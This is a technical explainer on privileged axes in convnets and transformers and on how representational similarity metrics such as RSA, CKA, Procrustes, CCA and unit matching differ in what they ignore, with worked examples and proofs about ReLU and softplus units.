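# Privileged axes and representational similarity in convnets and transformers

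## Axes, rotations and what makes an axis privileged

A privileged axis is the direction of a single unit in a layer's activity space, where that direction matters more than a random one. The idea comes up whenever researchers compare two neural networks, or a network with a brain. They can compare the overall geometry of the responses, which is how similar the activity is for different inputs, or they can look for a match for each unit in the other system. These methods can give opposite results for the same pair of networks, because two layers can have the same distances between all inputs and still have no matching units.

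The choice matters in practice because interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the parts of a trained network compute, often study one unit at a time. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) argue that if the units are arbitrary, studying them reveals no more than studying random directions would. Comparing representations by distances alone, however, misses some of the units' meaning if they do carry meaning of their own.

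Most of the evidence comes from convolutional networks, or convnets, and transformers. Convnets process images by sliding small filters across them, and each filter produces one channel of output. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, they keep a vector, called the residual stream, that each layer updates. A "unit" here means a single neuron, a convnet channel or one coordinate of the residual stream.

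### One cloud of points, many sets of axes

To describe a layer, researchers show the network a fixed set of inputs, called stimuli, and record each unit's activation (its output value). These activations form a matrix X with one row per stimulus and one column per unit. This activation matrix is the layer's representation of those stimuli.

Each row of a layer's response matrix holds the whole layer's response to one stimulus, and each column holds one unit's response to all the stimuli. The rows form a cloud of points in a space with one axis per unit, and these axes are the layer's native axes. The columns are the units' tuning profiles. Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, treat these as complementary views of the same data.

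An example layer has two units and receives four stimuli: a blank image, a face, a house, and a picture with both. Unit 1 responds to faces and unit 2 to houses. Rotating the axes gives two new ones, P = 0.6 × unit 1 − 0.8 × unit 2 and Q = 0.8 × unit 1 + 0.6 × unit 2.

| Stimulus | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Axis P | Axis Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Face | 5 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| House | 0 | 5 | −4 | 3 |
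| Face and house | 5 | 5 | −1 | 7 |

The points have not moved relative to one another. In both descriptions, the face is about 7.1 from the house and exactly 5 from the combined picture. The columns differ, though. Unit 1 is easy to name, but no simple label fits axis P, whose values are 0, 3, −4 and −1. The distances give no reason to prefer either pair of columns, and because the angle of the turn was arbitrary, infinitely many other pairs would describe the cloud equally well.

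The same holds in any number of dimensions. An orthogonal transformation rotates or reflects activation space, replacing X with XR, where R is a square matrix with RRᵀ = I. The layer's similarity matrix, XXᵀ, contains the inner product of every pair of stimulus responses, and it stays the same because (XR)(XR)ᵀ = XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. Any method that uses only distances or inner products, as the most common similarity metrics do, therefore gives the same result before and after a rotation.

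### What the next layer can undo

Whether the choice of axes matters depends on what the network does next with the activations. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) starts with a network of two linear layers, f(x) = W₂W₁x. If an orthogonal matrix O rotates the first layer's output to OW₁x, replacing W₂ with W₂O⁻¹ keeps the network's output the same, since W₂O⁻¹OW₁x = W₂W₁x.

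For example, suppose the next layer subtracts the house response in the table from the face response, with weights of 1 on the face unit and −1 on the house unit. Its outputs for the four stimuli are 0, 5, −5 and 0. Weights of 1.4 on axis P and 0.2 on axis Q give exactly the same outputs, so the outputs alone don't show which axes the layer used.

Most networks apply a nonlinear function between linear steps, usually to each coordinate separately. The most common example is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. On the native axes of the example, ReLU changes nothing because no entry is negative. On the rotated axes, it replaces the −4 and the −1 with zero. The house becomes (0, 3) and the combined picture becomes (0, 7), so both now lie on one line through the blank image at (0, 0). Any linear readout that gives 0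 for the blank image, with or without an added constant, must now give the combined picture 7/3 of its output for the house. It therefore cannot produce the outputs the network needs, which are −5 for the house and 0 for the combined picture.

If two units are swapped before a ReLU, a later linear step can undo the swap, because ReLU treats every coordinate alike. It can also undo multiplying a unit by a positive number. But a general rotation mixes coordinates before ReLU acts on them, and a later linear step cannot in general separate them again.

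Brown and colleagues tested whether training could compensate for this. They took a small convnet that classified the ten categories of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with 92% accuracy. They applied a random rotation to the first layer just before its nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained all the later ones, then repeated the procedure layer by layer. Retraining did not recover the lost accuracy, and the error rose about as much as it did when the frozen layers had random, untrained weights. Other evidence comes from changing the nonlinearity. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) describes networks with new activation functions built around a non-standard set of axes. Their activations clustered around those axes and no others, so the form of the function determined which axes were special in those networks.

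### Symmetry, invariance and two grades of alignment

A symmetry is a transformation that leaves some chosen property of an object unchanged. Replacing W₁ and W₂ with OW₁ and W₂O⁻¹ is a symmetry of the linear network because it changes the weights but none of the outputs. Such changes are called function-preserving. Sets of stimuli can also have symmetries. For example, if a set of photographs contains the mirror image of every picture, mirroring them all leaves the set unchanged.

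Invariance is a property of a measurement. A similarity score is invariant to rotation if rotating either representation never changes the score. A metric's invariances don't necessarily match the symmetries of the networks and stimuli.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, define two grades of agreement between networks, which they apply to the values just before the nonlinearity. Networks A and B have *weak alignment* at a layer if a single affine map (a linear map plus a shift) carries A's activations to B's for every stimulus in the task:

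z_B(x) = T z_A(x) + a.

The map must be injective, meaning that it never sends two different points to the same point. *Strong alignment* also requires each unit of A to have its own partner in B, whose value equals that of the original unit up to a nonzero scale factor. Units can therefore be reordered and rescaled but not mixed.

If network A has units 1 and 2 from the table, and network B has axes P and Q as its units, the two are weakly aligned, since a rotation is an affine map, and all their distances match. They are not strongly aligned, because no column of B is a multiple of a column of A. If B instead copies A but doubles the values of unit 1, the two are strongly aligned, but the distance between face and house grows from 7.1 to 11.2. With ReLU units, B could halve the outgoing weights of unit 1 and produce exactly the same outputs as A. So neither matching distances nor matching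 units guarantees the other. Yamins and Nayebi prove that for networks without redundant units, on a sufficiently hard task, weak alignment at two adjacent layers implies strong alignment at the earlier one.

### Two senses of "privileged"

De Varda and colleagues distinguish two senses in which an axis can be "privileged". The first is *convergence*, which means that the axis recurs across independent systems, such as networks trained from different random starting weights, networks of different design, or a network and a brain. This can be tested without knowing what the axis means. The second is *content*, which means that the axis lines up with an interpretable feature, such as sentiment or grammatical number, and testing for it requires an outside label to compare with the axis.

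An axis can recur across training runs without matching any single feature that a person would name. For example, ten runs might each produce a unit that responds to both car wheels and cats' faces. An axis can also match a nameable feature without recurring. This would happen if one run produced a unit for wheels alone, while the other nine spread the same information across a mixture of fifty units.

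An axis can also matter inside a network without being privileged in the sense of convergence. Alongside their rotation experiment, Brown and colleagues matched the units of separately trained convnets one-to-one as well as they could and measured how strongly the pairs correlated. The correlation stayed almost constant as they widened the networks up to 32-fold, and in all but the narrowest networks it was lower for trained networks than for untrained ones. They concluded that good solutions need suitable axes but that no unique set exists. In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) found more support for convergence. They tested a "convergent basis hypothesis", that trained networks arrive at similar tuning curves, against an "arbitrary basis hypothesis", that networks share a geometry but their axes can point in any direction. They found that axes aligned more than chance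 would predict across varied architectures and training data. The different baselines help reconcile these findings. Khosla and Williams compared networks with rotated copies of themselves, and two networks can align better than their rotated copies while still being far from a unit-for-unit match.

Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated features. De Varda and colleagues argue that such units can be privileged, because a unit can respond to several features and still carry more information about some of them than a random mixture of all the units would. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) note in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that when the axes are arbitrary, a feature contributes about 1/√d of its magnitude to each of d coordinates. In a layer of 1,024 units that is about 0.03, and the largest of the 1,024 shares would be roughly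 0.1 by chance. A unit with a share of 0.3 in each of two features would be polysemantic, but much more closely aligned with both than chance would predict.

The rotation test applies to both senses and works mainly by comparing the network's native axes with chance. De Varda and colleagues take a target, either the units of another system or a labelled feature, and find the network axis that correlates best with each target dimension. They score the match on stimuli held out from the search. Then they gradually rotate the network's axes until the orientation is fully random, repeating the search at each step. Rotation preserves distances, so a drop in the score can only come from losing the native axes. They also search for the rotation that gives the highest score and use that score as a ceiling. Fully arbitrary native axes would score no better than random ones, and perfectly matched axes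 would reach the ceiling. In 12 language models, the native axes scored between the two.

### Where the question comes from

Neuroscientists have argued for decades over whether to study single neurons or populations. The best-known successes of the single-neuron approach include finding cells in the primary visual cortex tuned to the orientation of edges. Others study populations, partly because many neurons in the frontal lobes show mixed selectivity, responding to several task variables at once. Popular methods of analysis take the population approach and ignore the tuning of individual neurons. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) challenged this practice with evidence that axes agree between individuals, between networks, and between networks and brains. Some of the older dispute may be about vocabulary.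 *Clarifying and reconciling different perspectives on the structure of the neural code* (Khosla, Benna and colleagues, 2026) points out that many supposed properties of the neural code depend on the axes chosen to describe it.

The phrase "privileged basis" (a basis is a full set of axes) appears in interpretability research in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). They observed that one could rotate a transformer's residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behaviour. They expected the neurons in a transformer's MLP layers to be different, because the activation function there should encourage features to line up with individual neurons. In the ideal case described in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), each neuron in an image classifier fires only for one visual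 feature, such as the colour red, but real networks mostly fall short of this.

Both lines of work raise the same two questions. Which differences between two representations should a similarity metric ignore? Which axes does a network's computation fix, so that no later layer could compensate for a rotation away from them?

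## What RSA, CKA, Procrustes and unit matching each ignore

A similarity metric takes the activation matrices of two layers, recorded on the same stimuli, and returns one number. It ignores any transformation of the activations that leaves that number unchanged. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, argue that a metric should ignore exactly the transformations that turn a representation into an equivalent one. These transformations vary from case to case. For example, some word embeddings (vectors that stand for words) have axes that run between opposites such as "bright" and "dark", and rotating the embeddings would destroy the meaning of those axes.

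Three small layers of two units each show how the metrics differ. Layer A's units respond to four stimuli with u₁ = ½(1, 1, −1, −1) and u₂ = ½(1, −1, 1, −1). Layer B is A rotated by 45 degrees. Layer C keeps A's axes but triples the first unit's responses, so its units are 3u₁ and u₂.

| Stimulus | A: unit 1, unit 2 | B: unit 1, unit 2 | C: unit 1, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.71, 0 | 1.5, 0.5 |
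| 2 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, −0.71 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.71 | −1.5, 0.5 |
| 4 | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.71, 0 | −1.5, −0.5 |

The points in A form a square with sides of length 1, those in B form the same square rotated by 45 degrees, and those in C form a rectangle three times as long as it is high. Most metrics first centre each unit by subtracting its mean over the stimuli, but the columns of A, B and C already have a mean of zero. Below, X and Y are the centred activation matrices of two layers, n is the number of stimuli, and ‖X‖ is the Frobenius norm of X, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

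### RSA: correlating two lists of similarities

Neuroscientists use representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare brain regions without pairing up their neurons. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, describes RSA in terms of two functions. The inner function scores the similarity of every pair of stimuli within one layer. For n stimuli, this gives n(n−1)/2 scores, which are the entries on one side of the similarity matrix's diagonal. The outer function, usually a correlation, compares the scores from two layers.

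With inner products as the inner function, layer A's list for the pairs 1–2, 1–3, 1–4, 2–3, 2–4 and 3–4 is 0, 0, −0.5, −0.5, 0, 0. Layer B has the same list, so RSA gives A and B a score of 1. Layer C's list is 2, −2, −2.5, −2.5, −2, 2, and its Pearson correlation with A's is 0.59. Tripling one unit in C makes stimuli 1 and 2 look alike, because they differ only in the other unit.

Other choices of function change the score. Using Euclidean distances instead of inner products gives a score of 0.56 for A and C. Comparing the ranks of those distances (Spearman correlation) gives 0.87, because ranks discard how much longer the rectangle's long sides are than its short ones. An RSA score is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher states both functions.

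Whether RSA ignores rotation also depends on its inner function, which compares two stimuli. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) gives a sufficient condition: RSA ignores rotation if the inner function does. Inner products and Euclidean distances meet this condition, but correlation distance (1 minus the correlation between two stimuli's response patterns across units) does not.

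The face and house from the earlier two-unit example show how badly it can fail. On the native axes their patterns are (5, 0) and (0, 5). Subtracting each pattern's mean over the units leaves (2.5, −2.5) and (−2.5, 2.5), whose correlation is −1. On the rotated axes P and Q the patterns are (3, 4) and (−4, 3). Subtracting the means leaves (−0.5, 0.5) and (−3.5, 3.5), whose correlation is +1, so the correlation distance has fallen from 2, its maximum, to 0. With only two units a correlation can only be 1 or −1, so larger layers change less abruptly, but the cause is the same. A pattern's mean over units measures how far it lies along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), in which all units rise together. The native axes define that direction, and a rotation generally turns the cloud of points relative to it, while reordering the units does not.

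Published tables of invariances differ on whether RSA is invariant to rotation. Klabunde and colleagues list default RSA as sensitive to rotation, but note that this depends on the similarity function. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, list RSA with Pearson correlation as rotation-invariant. That is right if Pearson correlation is used only to compare the two similarity matrices, but not if it is also used to compare stimuli across units.

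### CKA: the angle between two similarity matrices

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) starts from the same similarity matrix. In its linear form, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought to the comparison of neural networks, the steps are to centre the units, form XXᵀ and YYᵀ, and take the cosine of the angle between these two matrices as if each were one long vector:

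CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

The numerator can be written in terms of units rather than stimuli because the inner product of XXᵀ and YYᵀ equals the sum of the squared inner products between every unit of X and every unit of Y. Comparing the two layers' similarities for all pairs of stimuli therefore gives the same total as comparing all pairs of units across layers. Kernel versions replace the inner product between stimuli with another similarity function, such as one that decreases with distance.

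CKA is 1 between A and B, and 0.78 between A and C. For A and C, XᵀY has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the numerator is 9 + 1 = 10. The denominator is √2 × √82.

RSA and CKA differ in what they remove from the similarity matrices before comparing them. Yamins and Nayebi write both as the cosine between two projected matrices. The CKA projection removes the effect of shifting all the points together and keeps everything else, including the diagonal. When RSA uses inner products and Pearson correlation, its projection removes the diagonal and the mean of the off-diagonal entries.

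Suppose we add 1 to the response of A's first unit to every stimulus. The distances between stimuli don't change, so RSA on Euclidean distances between the original and shifted layers is 1. CKA is also 1, but RSA on inner products falls to 0.38 without centring the units first. Suppose instead that we add four units to A, each responding with 1 to a different stimulus and 0 to the other three. This adds 1 to each diagonal entry of the similarity matrix and leaves the other entries unchanged, so RSA on inner products stays at 1 while CKA drops to 0.94.

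The difference between RSA and CKA disappears if RSA adopts CKA's centring, and *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) treats centred RSA as equivalent to CKA. Removing the row and column means from a matrix of squared Euclidean distances gives the centred inner products multiplied by −2, and the cosine between two matrices centred this way is exactly linear CKA.

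### Procrustes: the best rotation

Orthogonal Procrustes analysis works on the points themselves. After centring both layers and scaling each to a norm of 1, it finds the rotation or reflection Q that brings one cloud closest to the other:

d(X, Y) = min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖.

For layers scaled to a norm of 1, the minimum squared distance is 2 − 2‖XᵀY‖\*. Here ‖·‖\* is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches space along its own perpendicular directions. The Procrustes cosine, ‖XᵀY‖\* / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖), expresses the same information as a similarity score. It needs no prior scaling and also applies when the layers have different numbers of units.

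B is a rotation of A, so their distance is 0 and their cosine is 1. A is a square and C is a rectangle, so no rotation turns A into C. For this pair, the singular values of XᵀY are 3 and 1, so the cosine is (3 + 1) / (√2 × √10) = 0.89 and the distance is 0.46.

### Regression and CCA: the best linear map

Linear regression allows stretching as well as rotation. It predicts each unit of Y from a weighted sum of the units of X, and the score is the share of Y's variance that the best weights W explain:

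R² = 1 − min over W of ‖Y − XW‖² / ‖Y‖².

It gives a perfect score to A and B, and also to A and C, because a weight of 3 or ⅓ undoes the tripling. The score also depends on which representation is used to predict the other. If X contains everything in Y and more, X predicts Y perfectly but Y predicts only part of X.

The score also ignores different changes in each layer. Applying any invertible linear map to the predictor X doesn't change the fit, because new weights can undo the map. Rotating the target Y doesn't change the pooled R² above, but amplifying one unit of Y makes that unit count for more. Neuroscientists often compute a correlation for each target neuron or voxel (a small volume of brain tissue in a scan) and average the results. This average ignores the scale of each target unit but, unlike the pooled R², depends on the target's axes.

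Ridge regression penalises large weights by adding λ‖W‖² to the loss. Researchers use it when there are many units relative to stimuli, where plain regression would fit noise, and they score it on held-out stimuli. Rotating the predictor doesn't change the penalty, because the rotated weights have the same norm, but rescaling individual units does. With λ = 1 and no held-out stimuli, C predicts A with an R² of 0.87 and A predicts C with an R² of 0.75. Both approach 1 as λ approaches 0.

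Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) treats the two layers symmetrically. It finds the weighted sum of X's units and the weighted sum of Y's units that correlate most strongly, then repeats the search among sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The usual score is the mean of these canonical correlations. This score is 1 both for A and B and for A and C, and it is unchanged by any invertible linear map of either layer.

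Researchers disagree about whether a metric should be this permissive. Raghu and colleagues argued in 2017 that it should, because a later linear step can undo any such map, just as it can undo a rotation. Kornblith and colleagues reply that these maps affect training, because gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most. They also found that networks trained from different random starting weights develop similar directions of large variance. CCA gives these directions no more weight than those with very little variance.

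Kornblith and colleagues' other objection is that a metric invariant to all invertible linear maps must give the same score to every layer that has at least as many units as there are stimuli and a full-rank activation matrix. They prove this by showing that an invertible linear map can turn any such layer into any other. In the four-stimulus example, any three linearly independent centred units span all possible centred responses, so CCA would be 1 between two layers of random noise. Convnets often have layers wide enough for this to matter, and in their tests on convnets, CCA was much worse than CKA at finding corresponding layers.

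Two variants of CCA reduce the problem. Singular vector CCA first keeps only the main directions of variance, typically enough to explain 99% of it. Projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to canonical correlations that account for more of the original activity. Unlike standard CCA, neither variant ignores every invertible linear map, but singular vector CCA still ignores those after which the retained directions span the same space.

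Kornblith and colleagues prefer metrics that ignore rotation but not every linear map. They point out that if a network's random starting weights have no preferred direction, inserting a fixed rotation of the activations doesn't change the distribution of training runs. This is a good reason to think the next layer's weights don't depend on the axes it receives, but it doesn't establish that the units' own axes are arbitrary, because the nonlinearity has already acted on each unit separately.

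### Matching units one by one

Permutation matching replaces the rotation in Procrustes analysis with a reordering:

d(X, Y) = min over P of ‖X − YP‖,

where P is a permutation matrix, which can only reorder units. N units have N! possible orders, far too many to try, but standard algorithms for assignment problems find the best one in time proportional to N³.

With each layer scaled to a norm of 1, the unit-matching distance between A and its rotated version B is 0.77, while the Procrustes distance is 0. Between A and C, both distances are 0.46, because the best rotation leaves every unit in place. Scaling each layer does not remove the difference in size between C's two units. To remove it too, a researcher can centre each unit, scale it to length 1, and average the correlations between matched units. This average is 1 for A and C, and 0.71 for A and B, since each unit of B mixes both units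 of A equally.

One-to-one matching requires layers of equal size. Pairing each unit in one layer with its most similar unit in the other, even if several units share a partner, removes that requirement but tends to make any sufficiently wide network look similar to everything. *Soft Matching Distance* gives an example in which networks X and Y have three units each, with no similarity between them, and a third network Z has copies of all six. Every unit in X and Y has a perfect partner in Z, so X and Y both score 1 against Z, even though they score 0 against each other.

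Soft matching, which Khosla and Williams proposed in the same paper, prevents this by making every unit count. Each of the Nₓ units in X has a weight of 1/Nₓ to distribute among the units in Y, and each of the N_y units in Y must receive a total of 1/N_y. A table of non-negative numbers Pᵢⱼ records how much weight goes from unit i to unit j. The correlation score is the largest achievable value of

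Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ corr(xᵢ, yⱼ),

and the soft matching distance instead minimises the weighted sum of squared differences between units and takes the square root. In the example, X and Y each score 0.5 against Z, because half of Z's units have no counterpart. For layers of equal size an optimal solution pairs the units one-to-one, so the correlation score equals the average correlation of the best pairing, and the distance equals the permutation distance divided by √N.

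### The invariances side by side

The scores for the example are as follows. RSA here uses inner products and Pearson correlation, and regression has no penalty.

| Metric | A and B (rotated) | A and C (one unit tripled) |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 1 | 0.59 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.78 |
| Procrustes cosine | 1 | 0.89 |
| Linear regression, either direction | 1 | 1 |
| CCA | 1 | 1 |
| Matching correlation | 0.71 | 1 |

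These results follow from the metrics' general invariances. "Yes" in the next table means the score never changes. All scaling factors are positive, and the Procrustes and matching distances apply to layers scaled to a norm of 1.

| Metric | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Per-unit scaling | Any invertible linear map | Reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, inner products or Euclidean distance | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
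| RSA, correlation distance across units | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Procrustes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Linear regression, changes to predictor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ridge with a fixed penalty, changes to predictor | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Linear or ridge regression (pooled R²), changes to target | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
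| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permutation and soft matching distance | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Matching correlation | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

No metric in the table ignores both rotation and per-unit scaling without also ignoring all invertible linear maps, and Kornblith and colleagues explain why none can. Every invertible matrix is the product of a rotation or reflection, a separate stretch along each axis, and another rotation or reflection, so a metric that ignores each of these steps must also ignore their product.

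This restricts the choice of metric for ReLU networks, where the next layer can undo a positive rescaling of any unit. A metric that ignores those rescalings must either depend on the native axes, as the matching correlation does, or ignore every invertible linear map, as CCA does. CKA, Procrustes and RSA do neither, so their scores change with rescalings that don't affect what the network computes.

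All these methods compare where points lie in activation space, so bending a representation generally changes their scores. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino give the example of a flat sheet and the same sheet rolled up. Distances along the surface are identical, but Procrustes and CKA give a large difference. Metric similarity analysis, which they propose as an alternative, compares how two networks stretch the set of inputs around each point. It is also unaffected by rotation, so it cannot detect whether units match.

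### One family of distances

Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, bring several of these methods under one formula:

d(X, Y) = min over T in G of ‖φ(X) − φ(Y)T‖.

Here φ is a preprocessing step such as centring, and G is the set of transformations to ignore. The formula gives permutation matching if G contains only reorderings, and Procrustes if G contains all rotations and reflections.

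The result is a proper distance if the members of G preserve lengths and form a group, meaning that undoing any of them, or applying two in succession, gives another member. Aligning X to Y then gives the same distance as aligning Y to X, and the distances obey the triangle inequality, which means the distance from X to Y is never more than the distance from X to Z plus the distance from Z to Y. Clustering methods rely on this inequality when they group networks. Standard scores based on RSA, CKA and CCA can violate it, though a small change often fixes this. For CCA, taking the arccosine of the mean canonical correlation is enough.

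Stretches do not preserve lengths, so G cannot include them, but φ can remove them beforehand. Whitening rescales a layer so that it varies equally in all directions, and Procrustes on whitened layers gives a version of CCA. Williams and colleagues also define a partial form of whitening, which lets a researcher choose how much differences in variance count. It multiplies the centred activations by αI + (1 − α)(XᵀX)^(−1/2), so α = 1 gives Procrustes and α = 0 gives CCA. For layers A and C, α = ½ changes the rectangle's proportions from 3:1 to 2:1 and raises the cosine from 0.89 to 0.95.

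A convolutional layer outputs a grid of positions for each channel. Flattening the grid makes every position in every channel a separate unit, so Procrustes can mix positions freely and treats a layer with a scrambled spatial layout as equivalent to the original. Williams and colleagues instead allow only rotations among channels and shifts of the whole grid. The best shifts in their tests were usually close to zero, and without shifts the calculation reduces to ordinary Procrustes with each position counted as an extra stimulus. Their distance also converged with fewer images than the flattened distance, which was still rising after all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. In general, the more transformations a metric can use to align two layers, the more stimuli it needs to avoid fitting accidental similarities.

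### What a high score on one metric guarantees

CKA and Procrustes both depend on the singular values sᵢ of XᵀY, which measure how strongly the two layers share each direction of variation. The numerator of CKA is the sum of their squares, Σsᵢ², while Procrustes uses their sum, Σsᵢ. Squaring makes CKA depend more on the strongest shared directions. In the example, tripling a unit lowers CKA to 0.78, while the Procrustes cosine falls that far only when the unit is multiplied by nine. As the first unit grows without limit, both scores approach 0.71, and RSA approaches 0.5.

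Kornblith and colleagues show that CCA's mean squared correlation adds up the squared overlaps between the two layers' principal directions with equal weight. CKA adds up the same overlaps but weights each one by the variance of both directions. Two layers that agree only in directions of very low variance can therefore have a substantial CCA score and a CKA near zero.

Yamins and Nayebi prove that a linear CKA close to 1 guarantees a good Procrustes fit and a good regression fit. The proof has three steps:

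1. If the CKA is c, the two centred similarity matrices, each scaled to a norm of 1, differ by a squared distance of exactly 2(1 − c). A high CKA therefore means nearly equal similarity matrices.
2. Two layers with nearly equal similarity matrices must have nearly equal activations after a suitable rotation and one overall scaling. A standard matrix inequality bounds the remaining error.
3. That rotation and scaling together form a linear map. Regression searches over all linear maps, so its best fit is at least as good.

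The resulting bound on the regression error is

1 − R² ≤ √(2r(1 − c)) × ‖YYᵀ‖ / ‖Y‖²,

where r is the rank of the difference between the two similarity matrices after scaling them to the same norm. It applies to the best fit without a ridge penalty. For predicting C from A, with c = 0.78 and r = 2, it guarantees an R² of only 0.15, although the true value is 1. Because of the square root, the bound tightens slowly as c approaches 1. Yamins and Nayebi derive a faster rate, with an error proportional to 1 − c, for families of layers whose rank is fixed and whose nonzero variances stay above some minimum. The proof depends on the linear form of CKA. With a nonlinear kernel, even a CKA of 1 need not imply a linear relationship between the layers.

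However, two layers can carry exactly the same information in linear form and still have a low CKA. A and C predict each other perfectly, but their CKA is 0.78. Yamins and Nayebi show that copying units can push CKA towards zero while regression remains perfect.

Moderate scores are also hard to interpret because unrelated layers don't score zero. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that CKA between statistically independent layers rises with the ratio of units to stimuli. If both layers have d independent Gaussian units of equal variance, the expected CKA is roughly d/(n + d) for n stimuli. Two unrelated layers of 512 units would score about 0.34 on 1,000 stimuli and 0.05 on 10,000. Procrustes has a similar baseline. Gröger and colleagues estimate the baseline by shuffling the order of the stimuli in one layer and recomputing the score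 many times. They count a score as evidence of similarity only if it exceeds nearly all the shuffled scores.

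## How a coordinatewise nonlinearity singles out axes

A linear step after a ReLU cannot in general undo a rotation made before it, as the face and house example showed. Yamins and Nayebi use this fact to prove weak–strong equivalence, their theorem about weak and strong alignment. If one affine map relates two networks just before a nonlinearity, and another relates them just before the next nonlinearity, then every unit whose nonlinearity the task uses has a matching unit in the other network.

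### A proof in two dimensions

Suppose network A has two units, whose values before the ReLU are z₁ and z₂, and its next layer receives ReLU(z₁). Network B has the same activity rotated by 45 degrees, so its two units have the values

w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

ReLU(z₁) is flat where z₁ is negative and rises where z₁ is positive, so it bends along the line z₁ = 0. The table lists three points that run across this line near (0, 1).

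| z₁, z₂ | A: ReLU(z₁) | B: ReLU(w₁) | B: ReLU(w₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1, 1 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.1, 1 | 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

In both of B's columns, the middle value is halfway between the other two, because w₁ and w₂ are positive here and ReLU leaves positive values unchanged. Any weighted sum of these columns has the same property, with or without an added constant. In A's column, the middle value is 0 but the halfway value is 0.05, so no choice of weights in B's next layer can reproduce what A's next layer receives. B's units also bend, but along the two diagonals, where A's units don't.

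The general proof compares all the bends at once. When activity crosses the boundary z_j = 0, the slope of the next layer's values changes by an amount proportional to unit j's outgoing weights. The affine map between the two next layers is injective, so it cannot turn a nonzero change into zero, and B therefore bends exactly where A does. With more than two units, the boundaries are hyperplanes (flat surfaces with one dimension fewer than the space) instead of lines, but each of A's must still coincide with one of B's. Two affine functions that are zero on the same hyperplane are multiples of each other, so the unit in B equals the unit in A times a nonzero constant.

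This constant can be negative. Because ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, two units with inputs t and −t both change slope at t = 0 and differ only by a linear term.

### Smooth nonlinearities

Softplus, log(1 + eᵗ), is a smooth version of ReLU. Its curvature is highest at t = 0 and fades on both sides without reaching zero, so each unit produces a ridge of curvature instead of ReLU's crease.

The two-dimensional example still works. Suppose c₁ softplus(w₁) + c₂ softplus(w₂) equals softplus(z₁), perhaps after adding an affine function. Softplus(z₁) doesn't depend on z₂, so every second derivative that involves z₂ must be zero. Writing s for the curvature of softplus, the derivative taken twice in z₂ and the one taken once in each variable give

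c₁s(w₁) + c₂s(w₂) = 0 and c₁s(w₁) − c₂s(w₂) = 0.

Adding the equations gives c₁s(w₁) = 0. Since s is never zero, c₁ must be zero, and so must c₂. The rotated units therefore cannot reproduce the original one.

For larger layers, Yamins and Nayebi trace the curvature along a straight line through activity space, and each unit's ridge appears as a bump in that curvature. They match the narrowest bumps in the two networks first, subtract these, and repeat with the rest. They can do this because narrow bumps contain more high-frequency components than wide ones.

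Matching softplus units must have equal values, not just proportional ones as with ReLU. Multiplying a softplus unit's input by a constant changes the width of its bump, and changing its outgoing weights can't undo this because they affect only the height.

### Which units count as used

A ReLU unit counts as used if its input takes both positive and negative values on the task, it has at least one nonzero outgoing weight, and no other counted unit bends at the same inputs. A unit that fails any of these conditions adds no nonlinearity of its own. If a unit's input is always positive, ReLU passes it through unchanged, and a linear step can replace the unit. If the inputs to two units are positive multiples of each other, one unit can replace both.

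To connect this to the difficulty of a task, Yamins and Nayebi define m(ε) as the smallest number of used units with which a network of the given architecture can bring its loss down to ε. They define AxisAlign as the fraction of A's units that have an exact partner in B. If A's layer has d units and A reaches a loss of at most ε, then

AxisAlign ≥ m(ε)/d.

Suppose a layer has 512 units. If the task requires at least 384 of them, the theorem guarantees a match for at least 75% of the layer. If three used units are enough, it guarantees a match for only 0.6%.

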